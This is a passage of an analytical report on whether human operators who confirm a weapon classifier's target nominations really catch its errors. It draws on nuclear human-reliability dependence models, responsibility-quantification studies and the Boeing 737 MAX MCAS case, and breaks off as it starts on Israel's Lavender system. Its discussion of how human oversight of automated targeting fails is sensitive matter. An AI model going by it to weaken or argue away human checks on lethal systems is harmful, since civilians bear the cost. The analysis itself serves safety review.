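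SPAR-H also limits the credit for adding more checkers. The third error in a series must have at least moderate dependence, and the fourth at least high. Suppose a program adds a second approver and claims that each approver misses 10% of wrong nominations, so together they miss 1%. With moderate dependence at both steps, they miss about 5%. If the approvers are in the same crew and look at the same screen together, then under SPAR-H the second catches nothing that the first missed.

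Kelly and Boring also distinguish dependence from ordinary difficulty. Stress that makes everyone more error-prone increases k, but it creates dependence only if it changes how people relate to each other's work, as when operators start leaving decisions to their supervisor. This closely resembles a weapon operator who is short of time and starts leaving decisions to the classifier.

### How accurate the estimates are

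THERP's numbers come from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert judgment. Kelly and Boring write that the method "validates as well or better than any other technique." This only compares THERP with other methods, so its numbers could still be far off for a particular task.

The dependence formulas have weaker support than the rest. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights of 5%, 14% and 50% have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

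Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights by having students start up a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. They compared how often a student failed at a later action after failing at an earlier one with how often the student would fail at the later action anyway. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimated weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the 14% that THERP uses for moderate dependence.

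If this held for people who check targets, even the lowest weight would leave about 3% of engagements wrong in the example above. But the results are preliminary, and there is good reason to expect them to change. For each estimate, both actions failed in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials. A pair with no joint failures would have an estimated weight of zero, but the eight examples include no such pair, so they may exaggerate dependence. Yang and Park also took the basic error rate, one in 1,000, from SPAR-H instead of measuring it. If the students' real rate were 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. One person performing two steps of a procedure is also different from one person checking another's work.

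Analysts have also learned to distrust very low combined error probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities for several people can produce a figure that nobody with experience of real crews would believe, so some analysts set a minimum.

These weaknesses make THERP a poor source for an operator's detection rate. Nobody should accept a weapon because a formula gives 1.6% instead of 2.5% when the difference depends on an analyst choosing "low" over "moderate" dependence. THERP is more useful for questioning an assumption of zero dependence, which is the most favorable assumption a program can make and the easiest to make by accident.

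### What the nuclear regulator asks for

Around 2001, NRC inspectors found that some US nuclear plants had removed fire barriers, or had left too little space between duplicate safety systems, and relied instead on workers to take manual action if a fire broke out. NRC staff concluded that the existing rules did not allow this, even if the manual actions were feasible.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review license applications, describes how a plant can earn credit for a manual action. The chapter is guidance, not regulation, so an applicant may propose another method but must explain why it is acceptable.

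The plant first compares the time available with the time the operators need. The difference must leave a margin for uncertainty, and one acceptable margin is the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, the staff review the case more closely. The analysis may assume only the minimum crew, and only alarms and displays that would still work during the event.

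The chapter then recommends that people who did not do the analysis check it, at least for complex changes. Next, the plant runs the event in real time on a simulator that matches it. The participants must be the people who would normally do the job, and they must follow the written procedures. At existing plants, all crews take part. Their average time must be no longer than the analysis predicted, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available.

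This last requirement would be valuable for weapons. Suppose three crews detect 95%, 91% and 60% of wrong nominations. Their average is 82%, which is just enough to meet the 2% limit. But the third crew would leave 4.3% of its engagements wrong, and the other two crews' skill would not protect the civilians in its area. Under the NRC's approach, the program could not use the average to conceal the third crew's low detection rate.

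Credit must also be maintained, because changes in design, procedures or training can affect how well people perform. The plant must monitor whether operators keep the necessary skills, but it does not have to repeat the full simulator test. If operators cannot perform the action successfully, "automation should be considered," according to the chapter. Likewise, a weapons program whose operators fail their trial should improve the classifier or add an automatic block on firing near protected sites.

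The NRC's tests cannot be copied directly, because they mostly measure time, and a weapons operator can almost always tap "approve" before the deadline. The equivalent test would measure how many wrong nominations and how many correct ones the operator rejects in the time a real operation allows.

### An operator who sees only the image and the label

An operator may see only the image the classifier used and the label "rocket launcher," with no other sensor and nobody to ask.

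Under LOPA's independence test, the operator's credit depends on why the nomination is wrong. If the classifier misread a clear picture, the operator shares its camera but not its fault, and may see at once that the object is a hay trailer. But if dust, distance or a bad angle hides the part of the vehicle that matters, the fault is in the picture, and the operator is in the same position as someone waiting for an alarm from the broken sensor. The operator should get no credit for these errors.

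A program can therefore sort the classifier's wrong nominations by cause before it claims any credit for the operator's check. Suppose that 40 of 100 wrong nominations come from poor images and 60 from misread clear ones. If operators catch 90% of the 60 but none of the 40, they miss 46, and 4.9% of engagements are wrong. The program could meet the 2% limit with these operators only if no more than nine of the 100 errors came from poor images.

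The other tests are easier to apply. The operator is capable only if the display is large enough and stays up long enough for the operator to see the difference. The force maintains the safeguard by keeping crews trained and rested, and validates it with a trial on the classifier's own errors. Auditors could insert known false nominations into the operator's queue during exercises and count how many the operator confirms.

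An operator who has already read the label "rocket launcher" may look for features that confirm it, even in a clear picture, and the sorting does not capture this problem. Testers could measure it by showing some operators the image with the label and others the image alone.

SPAR-H's table gives no clear answer for this operator, who examines the same image as the classifier at nearly the same time. If the classifier counts as a different crew, dependence is moderate and 2.5% of engagements are wrong. If it counts as a member of the same crew in the same place, dependence is complete, so the operator catches none of the classifier's errors and 10% of engagements are wrong. Neither result meets the limit, and the fourfold difference between them shows that the table fits a machine poorly.

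### Where the comparison fails

THERP was designed for dependence between human tasks. Its categories concern crews, places and working relationships, and a classifier has none of these in the ordinary sense. More recent methods have the same limitation. In 2021 the NRC published a dependence model that examines how one failed human action changes the context of later ones. This is more informative than matching crews and places, but it still starts from a human action. Another NRC method assumes control-room crews who have trained together in set team structures, which a newly formed targeting cell may lack.

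The table also gives new information too little weight for this purpose. When the same crew performs two tasks close together in time and in the same place, SPAR-H assigns complete dependence whether or not new cues appear. But a new cue, such as a second camera view, may let an operator catch the error.

The presence of an enemy is a bigger difference, as it was in the comparison with crack inspectors. An enemy who hides launchers under farm tarpaulins makes every covered trailer look like a possible launcher to both the classifier and the operator, so more of the remaining errors will fool both. In the formula, a increases while k stays the same. A program that measured its operators before the enemy changed tactics could not have predicted this from their results on ordinary errors.

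Targets also change for reasons other than deception. A chemical plant can write down the level at which an alarm sounds and what the operator must do, and both may remain correct for years. But a force that moves from a desert to a town faces different vehicles and civilians and a different share of wrong nominations within days, so its figures for both the classifier and the operator may need replacing.

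Some differences favor the weapon. In a chemical plant, an operator who has left the room cannot stop an accident. A weapon that requires confirmation stays idle if nobody is at the screen, so the operator's absence does not cause a wrong strike, although a wrong approval still does.

Operator error is also easier to measure in targeting than in nuclear operations. Nuclear analysts rely on handbook estimates partly because serious accidents are rare and good crews seldom make errors in simulators. A targeting program can show its operators hundreds of recorded nominations in a few days, including the classifier's real mistakes, so it has much less reason to use an error rate from another field.

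## Two models of what a second check adds

Before a weapons program tests its operators on recorded nominations, two published models can help it estimate how much the operators are likely to contribute. One is a table in which a protected person or object is attacked only if the operator and the machine both make a mistake. The other is a mathematical model in which an operator decides on every engagement and can still have almost no influence on what gets hit.

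### When both checks have to fail

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues propose software that recognizes what a force must not attack, such as a hospital tent marked with a red cross or a person surrendering. People still choose the targets, but the software can block an attack. An appendix covers every combination of what is there, what the operator sees and what the machine detects.

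| Who sees the object as protected | If it is protected | If it is a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and machine | No attack | Target missed |
| Operator only | No attack | Target missed |
| Machine only | No attack | Target missed |
| Neither | Protected object attacked | Target attacked |

Devitt and colleagues state the defense-in-depth argument clearly. They call the software a safety net because it takes nothing away from what a careful person would do and sometimes catches a careless person's mistake. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which found that human error caused most of them. People missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants.

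Suppose the operator and the machine each miss 10% of protected objects. If their misses are independent, 1% of the objects will be missed by both. But if the machine misses half of the objects that the operator misses, 5% will be missed by both. That is roughly what nuclear analysts would call high dependence.

Both checks can miss the same thing if they use the same sensor. Devitt and colleagues point out that a colored marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and software that reads the same infrared picture could also miss a marking such as a red cross.

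The 1% and 5% are shares of protected objects, so they can be compared to a false positive rate but not to the share of engagements that are wrong. If the operator and the machine both checked the 10,000 non-targets in the earlier examples, a joint miss rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong attacks.

The table also shows that the extra check lets more lawful targets escape, because a target escapes if either the operator or the machine misidentifies it as a protected object. If each does so 5% of the time, independently, nearly 10% of lawful targets escape. An enemy can raise that figure by disguising tanks with red crosses.

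Operator confirmation reverses the roles, since the machine proposes and the person blocks, but the arithmetic is the same. The more important difference is that Devitt and colleagues add a machine to a process that stays as careful as before, so the result improves whether the joint miss rate is 1% or 5%. A program that asks for credit for operator confirmation wants to relax one check because the other exists. Suppose it accepts a classifier that misses 40% of protected objects instead of 10%. If the operator independently misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 4%. If the operator misses half of what the classifier missed, the joint rate is 20%, twice that of the 10% classifier with no operator.

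### When the operator sees the machine's verdict first

In operator confirmation, the operator's perception is not separate from the machine's, because the operator knows the classifier has already called the object a target. The table treats the two as separate facts.

Even without automation bias, an operator should judge an image differently after seeing the classifier's label. An unclear shape on a road is probably a civilian truck if most vehicles there are civilian. If a classifier that is right nine times in ten labels it a rocket launcher, it is probably a launcher. A sensible operator will therefore approve some images they would have rejected without the label, including some the classifier got wrong, so a miss rate measured without labels does not apply to operators who see them.

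### The Responsibility Quantification model

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, built a model that includes this effect in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They wanted to measure a person's causal responsibility, the share of the outcome that comes from the person rather than the machine. In the general model, the person and the machine can each gather information, analyze it, choose an action and carry it out.

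For a weapon whose operator must authorize each engagement, three variables are enough:

- Y is the machine's classification of an object as a target or a non-target.
- X is the operator's decision to engage or abort.
- Z is what the weapon does, which always matches X because the operator has the final word.

The operator's responsibility is then

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the operator's decision, a measure of how hard the decision is to predict. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0 if the decision is certain and 1 if both options are equally likely. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the machine's classification. Responsibility is 0% if the operator always follows the machine, because no entropy remains, and 100% if the operator ignores the machine, because the classification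 doesn't help us predict the decision.

Douer and Meyer get the probabilities from signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. The person and the machine each take a reading of an object. Readings are higher on average for targets than for other objects, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a sensitivity of 1 the readings overlap heavily, and at 3 only a little. The person and the machine each call the object a target if their reading is above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how common targets are and on how bad each kind of error would be.

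The model's assumptions favor the operator. It assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has information uncorrelated with the machine's, such as a camera image when the machine uses electronic signals. It also leaves out time, so an operator who must authorize each strike gets the same score as one who can only stop a strike already under way. In practice, the second arrangement is more dangerous when the operator is distracted. The operator in the model may also engage objects that the machine did not nominate, which confirmation alone does not allow.

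### A weak operator with the final word

In the paper's numerical example, one object in five is a target, and correctly sparing a non-target is worth two-thirds as much as correctly hitting a target. Douer and Meyer look at several pairings of operator and machine, including one in which the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. The calculation below uses a sensitivity of 3 for the machine and 1 for the operator.

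Of 1,000 objects, 200 are targets. The machine nominates 176 of them, along with 27 of the 800 non-targets, so 13.3% of its nominations are wrong. The operator takes a separate reading of each nomination, makes the best possible use of it, and rejects one of the 27 wrong nominations, a detection rate of about 4%. After this check, 12.9% of the approved nominations are still wrong.

The entropy of the operator's decisions is 0.73 before we know the machine's classifications and 0.016 afterward. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the operator a responsibility of about 2%. This is consistent with the paper's figure of less than 10% for a machine with three times the operator's sensitivity. The operator formally decides every engagement, but anyone who knows the machine's classifications can predict nearly all of those decisions.

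The operator's readings for targets and non-targets overlap so heavily that a reading is seldom strong enough to outweigh the machine's much more accurate one. Together, the two could reach a sensitivity of at most √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, which is barely better than the machine's 3. Because the operator defers to the machine on the strength of the evidence rather than out of laziness or bias, training to resist automation bias would not help.

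However, a low detection rate does not always mean low ability. The next table keeps the same machine and the same 203 nominations, and changes only how an operator with a sensitivity of 1 decides. It assumes that nobody engages an object the machine did not nominate, but this assumption barely changes the first row.

| How the operator decides | Wrong nominations rejected | Right nominations rejected | Approvals that are wrong | Responsibility |
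|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the reading, with the paper's values | 4% | 0.3% | 12.9% | 2% |
| Same, but sparing a non-target is worth ten times as much as hitting a target | 82% | 47% | 4.9% | 44% |
| Judges before seeing the machine's verdict, with the paper's values | 93% | 68% | 3.3% | 55% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 13.3% | 43% |

The operator who puts a high value on sparing non-targets is no better at telling them from real targets than the operator in the first row, but detects 82% of the wrong nominations instead of 4%. This operator also rejects nearly half of the real targets. A reviewer who receives a detection rate should therefore ask what the program told its operators about how serious a wrong strike is, and whether commanders will give the same instructions in the field.

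Operators who judge before seeing the machine's verdict also remove most of the errors, but they lose even more targets. A program could ask operators to record their judgment before seeing the verdict. This would at least show how often they change their minds afterward, and in which direction.

Responsibility does not measure usefulness. The coin-tossing operator has almost the same responsibility as the one who rejects 82% of the errors, but leaves the share of wrong engagements unchanged. A useful operator can also have low responsibility. If a machine makes 200 nominations from 1,000 objects and only two are wrong, an operator who rejects those two and approves the rest has a detection rate of 100% but a responsibility of only about 2%, because there was so little to correct.

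### A dairy where ignoring suspicions makes sense

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor tells the control room when a milk tank is empty, and an operator then starts a cleaning cycle. If the sensor is faulty and the tank still contains milk, the detergent ruins the milk. This happens about once a month among 30 tanks, so 99.975% of the alerts are correct.

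The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's true state nine times in ten by remembering when they last filled it. They could therefore suspect most of the false alerts, but they would also suspect one correct alert in ten. Correct alerts are so common that about 444 suspicions would be wrong for each one that was right. Climbing up to check an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, so checking every suspicious tank would waste about 333,000 shekels for each tank of milk it saved, while a false alert costs 5,040. The best operator therefore always obeys the alert, and both the detection rate and the responsibility are zero.

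The same ability would be much more useful in the earlier weapons example, where 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. An operator who judged correctly nine times in ten would suspect 90 of the 100 wrong nominations and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of the suspicions would be justified. A wrong strike is also far more serious than the loss of a tank of milk. As classifiers improve, though, the operator's position will become more like the dairy worker's, with more mistaken suspicions for each justified one.

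Douer and colleagues also asked five employees to judge an operator who had obeyed a false alert. The control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held the operator fully responsible, and the production worker largely agreed with them. Five people are too few to show a general tendency, but a weapons operator who approves a bad nomination could easily be held responsible too.

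*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later extends the model with measures for a single past event, which could make such judgments fairer. One measure compares the operator's action with the best action available, given what the operator knew at the time. An operator who approved a wrong nomination can get a perfect score if approval was the best choice on that information. This would help an investigator decide whether to blame the operator, but it would not help an acquisition authority estimate how often such approvals occur.

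### Experiments with students and rectangles

Real people do not always use information as well as the model assumes. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors who decided from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed a machine's verdict on the same item. The researchers changed the overlap to control how well the students could judge by length, and gave each student both a weak machine and an accurate one.

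| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Combined sensitivity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The predictions were fairly good except when weak students had an accurate machine. These students overestimated their own ability and overruled the machine too often. Student and machine together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, so these students would have done better to look only at the colored square.

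Another 30 students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two accurate machines. One was set to weigh the errors as the students did, and about 82% of its alarms were correct. The other almost never missed a defective item, but only 51% of its alarms were correct. With the first machine, measured responsibility was 43%, close to the result of the earlier experiment. With the second, it was 85%, higher than the predicted 73%.

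With the machine whose alarms were usually correct, a student who used the average cutoff would overrule about 31% of the false alarms and 7% of the correct ones. A student who used the best possible strategy would overrule 7% of the false alarms and fewer than 1% of the correct ones. With the machine whose alarms were wrong half the time, a student who used the average cutoff would overrule about 66% of the false alarms and 27% of the correct ones.

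The detection rate thus doubled because the students had more reason to distrust the machine, although their ability to judge length had not changed. If a program measures its operators' detection rate with an early classifier and then improves that classifier, the operators may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The weapon may still be safer overall, but the program has to measure the detection rate again before using that rate.

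### What the evidence says about automation bias

These students relied on the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias, which Sterz and colleagues consider particularly likely where systems are highly reliable. For the best kind of oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) require in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The weak students with the accurate machine did not meet this demanding standard.

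The laboratory task was also unlikely to reveal automation bias. The students saw each rectangle for 30 seconds, had nothing else to do, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A weapons operator may have a few seconds and several other duties, and may never find out who was in the vehicle. Those conditions give people more reason to stop checking and less chance to notice that they have stopped. The two 2026 studies of people supervising AI programming agents, which found misplaced confidence, come closer to those conditions, but they concern code.

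None of this evidence comes from targeting. The rectangles were a neutral laboratory task, the dairy study combined factory records with a questionnaire, and the weapons example in the 2018 paper is a calculation without participants. The experiments show that a weak operator may either defer to a good machine or interfere with it, but they cannot show which a particular crew will do.

Sterz and colleagues describe a design that might help with both problems. The machine gives a short list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a person picks from it. In certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a list. A display that offers "launcher or hay trailer" instead of "launcher" would at least show the operator what else the object might be.

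### What a reviewer can use

According to the decision table, a reviewer should count the protected objects that both the machine and the operator missed. If a program reports separate miss rates of 10% and 10%, the reviewer may multiply them, which assumes that the two checks fail independently. Testers can avoid this assumption by running both checks together, in the order and with the labels that crews will use. They would need 299 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of protected objects come under attack, or 59 to show that fewer than 5% do.

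The Responsibility Quantification model is more useful earlier, when a program is deciding whether to rely on an operator at all. If the operator will have a much poorer view than the classifier and the same priorities, the model predicts that a rational operator will approve nearly everything. The program can then give the operator a better source of information, or improve the classifier, before spending money on a trial. But the model requires sensitivities as inputs, and for a new weapon somebody still has to measure them.

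Neither model provides field data, and a favorable result from either is less trustworthy than an unfavorable one. The 1% figure holds only if misses are independent, and Douer and Meyer assume that the operator's information is uncorrelated with the classifier's, which is not true when the operator sees only the classifier's image.

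## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumed pilot response

Civil aviation can supply some of the field evidence that the two models lack. When Boeing assessed the safety of its 737 MAX airliner, it assumed pilots would correct an automated flight control if it malfunctioned. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Investigators then compared Boeing's assumptions with what the pilots did.

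### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle got too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

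The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a more cautious version of MCAS that Boeing had earlier put on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

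In March 2016 Boeing extended the airliner's MCAS software to lower speeds and raised its limit on stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and Boeing kept the software's earlier hazard rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found no documented safety analysis of the software after this change (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

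### How the pilots affected the hazard rating

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment must be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major," which covers failures that make an aircraft harder to control or give the crew more work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the reasons for this rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had concluded that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement and could return the aircraft to level flight. Boeing also expected that if the movement continued, pilots would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure with its own procedure, and switch off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

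A "major" rating did not require a second sensor. But under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance quoted by the House committee, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing relied on the pilots' response instead of a second sensor. If it had assumed that some crews would fail to respond and lose the aircraft, it would have had great difficulty justifying one sensor.

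Boeing's reliance on the pilots was also hard to see in its assessment. A chemical company that relies on an operator to respond to an alarm has to write down how often the response fails, and anyone can dispute that figure. Boeing instead assumed a timely response when it rated the severity of the system's failure, which amounts to giving the pilots a failure rate of zero.

Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous," which meant its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by borrowing another figure, a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the failure itself could have a probability of one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was never intended for this calculation.

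### The four-second assumption

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move a little over one degree in that time. Boeing expected pilots to overcome that much movement easily.

The assumed response times came from FAA guidance that tells test pilots to wait before reacting to a failure. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so the wait makes the test more realistic. Manufacturers seem to have used these waiting times to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond, although airline pilots do not expect a failure on a routine flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA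 study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second.

At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would reach its limit of 2.5 degrees after about nine seconds. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would therefore have to correct more than twice the movement that Boeing had assumed. Under the old limit of 0.6 degrees, the stabilizer would have stopped in just over two seconds at the same rate, however slowly the pilot responded. The redesign made the aircraft depend more on the pilot's response time, but Boeing kept the same assumption about that time.

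### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. The testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response regardless of what had activated MCAS, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

The simulator tests measured whether pilots could respond to MCAS alone. On a real flight, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that activates MCAS also affects the airspeed and altitude readings and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to recognize a runaway stabilizer with the column shaking and with warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

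### What the crews faced

The NTSB examined three flights on which a faulty sensor activated MCAS. The first two used the same Lion Air aircraft.

| Flight | Left sensor's reading above the right | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Noticed the unwanted movement, switched off the electric trim and flew on with manual trim | Landed |
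| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 automatic movements, but not the last few in full | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered the first movement in part, then apparently switched off the electric trim and later restored it | Crashed, 157 dead |

Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. That conclusion assumes the crew succeeds every time. If a crew has a 95% chance of fully countering each activation, and the attempts are independent, its chance of countering 20 in a row is about 36%. One incomplete correction may not cause a crash, but the effects of several can add up.

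The Ethiopian crew discussed the correct switches and appear to have used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Pilots can move the stabilizer with a hand wheel when the motor is off, but the wheel gets harder to turn at high speed. Flight data suggest that someone had switched the electric trim back on by about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

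The crew that landed had the same fault and warnings as the crew of Lion Air 610, so recovery was possible. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that none of the responses matched what Boeing had assumed. This refutes the assumption that crews would respond promptly, although three flights are too few to establish how often crews would recover.

### The slow response in Boeing's own test

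Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had judged the condition "catastrophic." Fortune (2020) reports that a Boeing employee wrote in a November 1, 2012, email, "The reaction time was long." CBS News reports that six internal documents noted the result over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

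Boeing later determined that pilots could respond within four seconds, and that finding contributed to the "major" rating, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One slow response is weak evidence of how pilots in general would perform, and the pilot was flying an early version of MCAS. But one failure is enough to invalidate a rating that depends on every crew responding in time. A reviewer who receives an operator's detection rate should ask for the results of every trial, including those the program ran before changing the display or the classifier.

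In December 2015, a Boeing engineer also asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test pilot found in June 2016 that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A review meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage repeated activations with familiar techniques, so the decision to keep the design relied on how pilots were expected to respond.

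### Why Boeing and the FAA considered the assumption standard

Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for the flight controls of all its models. These assumptions were consistent with federal regulations and with the FAA's flight-test guide, in which the agency told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve abnormal control forces. Pilots also knew the runaway stabilizer procedure well. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but identified no breach of the rules in its unfinished draft.

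This is a reasonable defense of Boeing's compliance. Every airliner depends on its pilots to handle some failures, and manufacturers can't run a new study of reaction times for each one. A shared assumption is useful if it is cautious enough. But nobody had checked that this one was cautious enough, and using it on every model did not make it more accurate. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were incorrect, according to CBS News.

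The argument that Boeing complied with the rules also has a weakness. The NTSB notes that the FAA let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly partly on the basis that the manufacturers had designed controls and warnings to minimize crew errors, but Boeing had not evaluated how the combined warnings would affect a crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that Boeing had relied on pilots before considering whether to eliminate the hazard or add protective features, contrary to its own instructions for safe design. The US military's safety standard ranks safety measures in much the same order as those instructions.

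### Recommendations and changes in the law

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The NTSB wanted Boeing and the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners to consider every warning that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to require displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action.

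The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers provide validated response times for each failure. It also recommended that the FAA check whether each "major" hazard that depends on the crew's action could be catastrophic. Weapons reviewers could easily make a similar check by asking what happens if the operator approves everything.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required major changes in how the FAA certifies airliners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *Division V* explains that manufacturers must adopt safety management systems that let employees report concerns confidentially. Confidential reporting could help a warning such as the ten-second result reach someone who will act on it.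 The act also requires the FAA to develop an education program on how automated flight decks affect human performance, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 49*.

Besides developing new procedures and training, Boeing changed the aircraft by adding layers of protection to MCAS. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft's return to service all concern the equipment. They are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabilizer.

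More than four years after the second crash, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association was still developing recommendations on assumptions about flight crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots (GAMA, 2023).

### How closely the case matches operator confirmation

Boeing accepted a single sensor because it assumed pilots would correct the sensor's errors. Similarly, a weapons program that counts an operator's confirmation toward its weapon's accuracy accepts a weaker classifier because it expects the operator to correct the classifier's errors. Both arguments depend on how people perform under the conditions they will face. Boeing took its figure for pilot response from guidance written for another purpose and tested pilots on an easier version of the problem, and a weapons program could make the same mistakes with its operators.

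The pilots' task was quite different from a confirming operator's. The pilots had to notice a malfunction, work out which of several problems was most urgent, and recover the aircraft while it got harder to control. A confirming operator has to reject a plausible proposal. The system presents the decision, and the weapon does nothing until the operator approves. Ten seconds of hesitation by the pilots could lead to a crash, but the same hesitation by a weapons operator would usually cause only a delay or a missed target.

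In other ways the operator's task is harder. The pilots could tell something was wrong because the column was shaking and the nose kept dropping. A false nomination may look like a correct one, and the operator may never learn that approving it was a mistake. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the crashes whether operators will catch 30% of false nominations or 82%.

The pilots' task is much closer to supervising a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it. That supervisor must also notice an error and intervene in time, and a delay can be fatal. A reviewer of such a weapon could apply the recommendations on response times almost directly, by requiring a trial in which supervisors do not know when an error will occur and must handle the other alarms that would accompany it.

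Two of the three crews could not save their aircraft, even though the pilots' own lives depended on their response. A program's operators may also be careful because lives are at stake and fail to respond correctly.

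## Lavender in Gaza

Several Israeli intelligence officers describe Lavender as software that nominated people as suspected militants after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They say the Israeli army in Gaza relied on the software's measured accuracy to make up for a weak human check, whereas Boeing relied on its pilots to make up for a weak sensor. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call Lavender a database and maintain that trained analysts identify every target themselves.

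### What +972 Magazine reported

The allegations come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an April 2024 investigation with its sister publication Local Call. It is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

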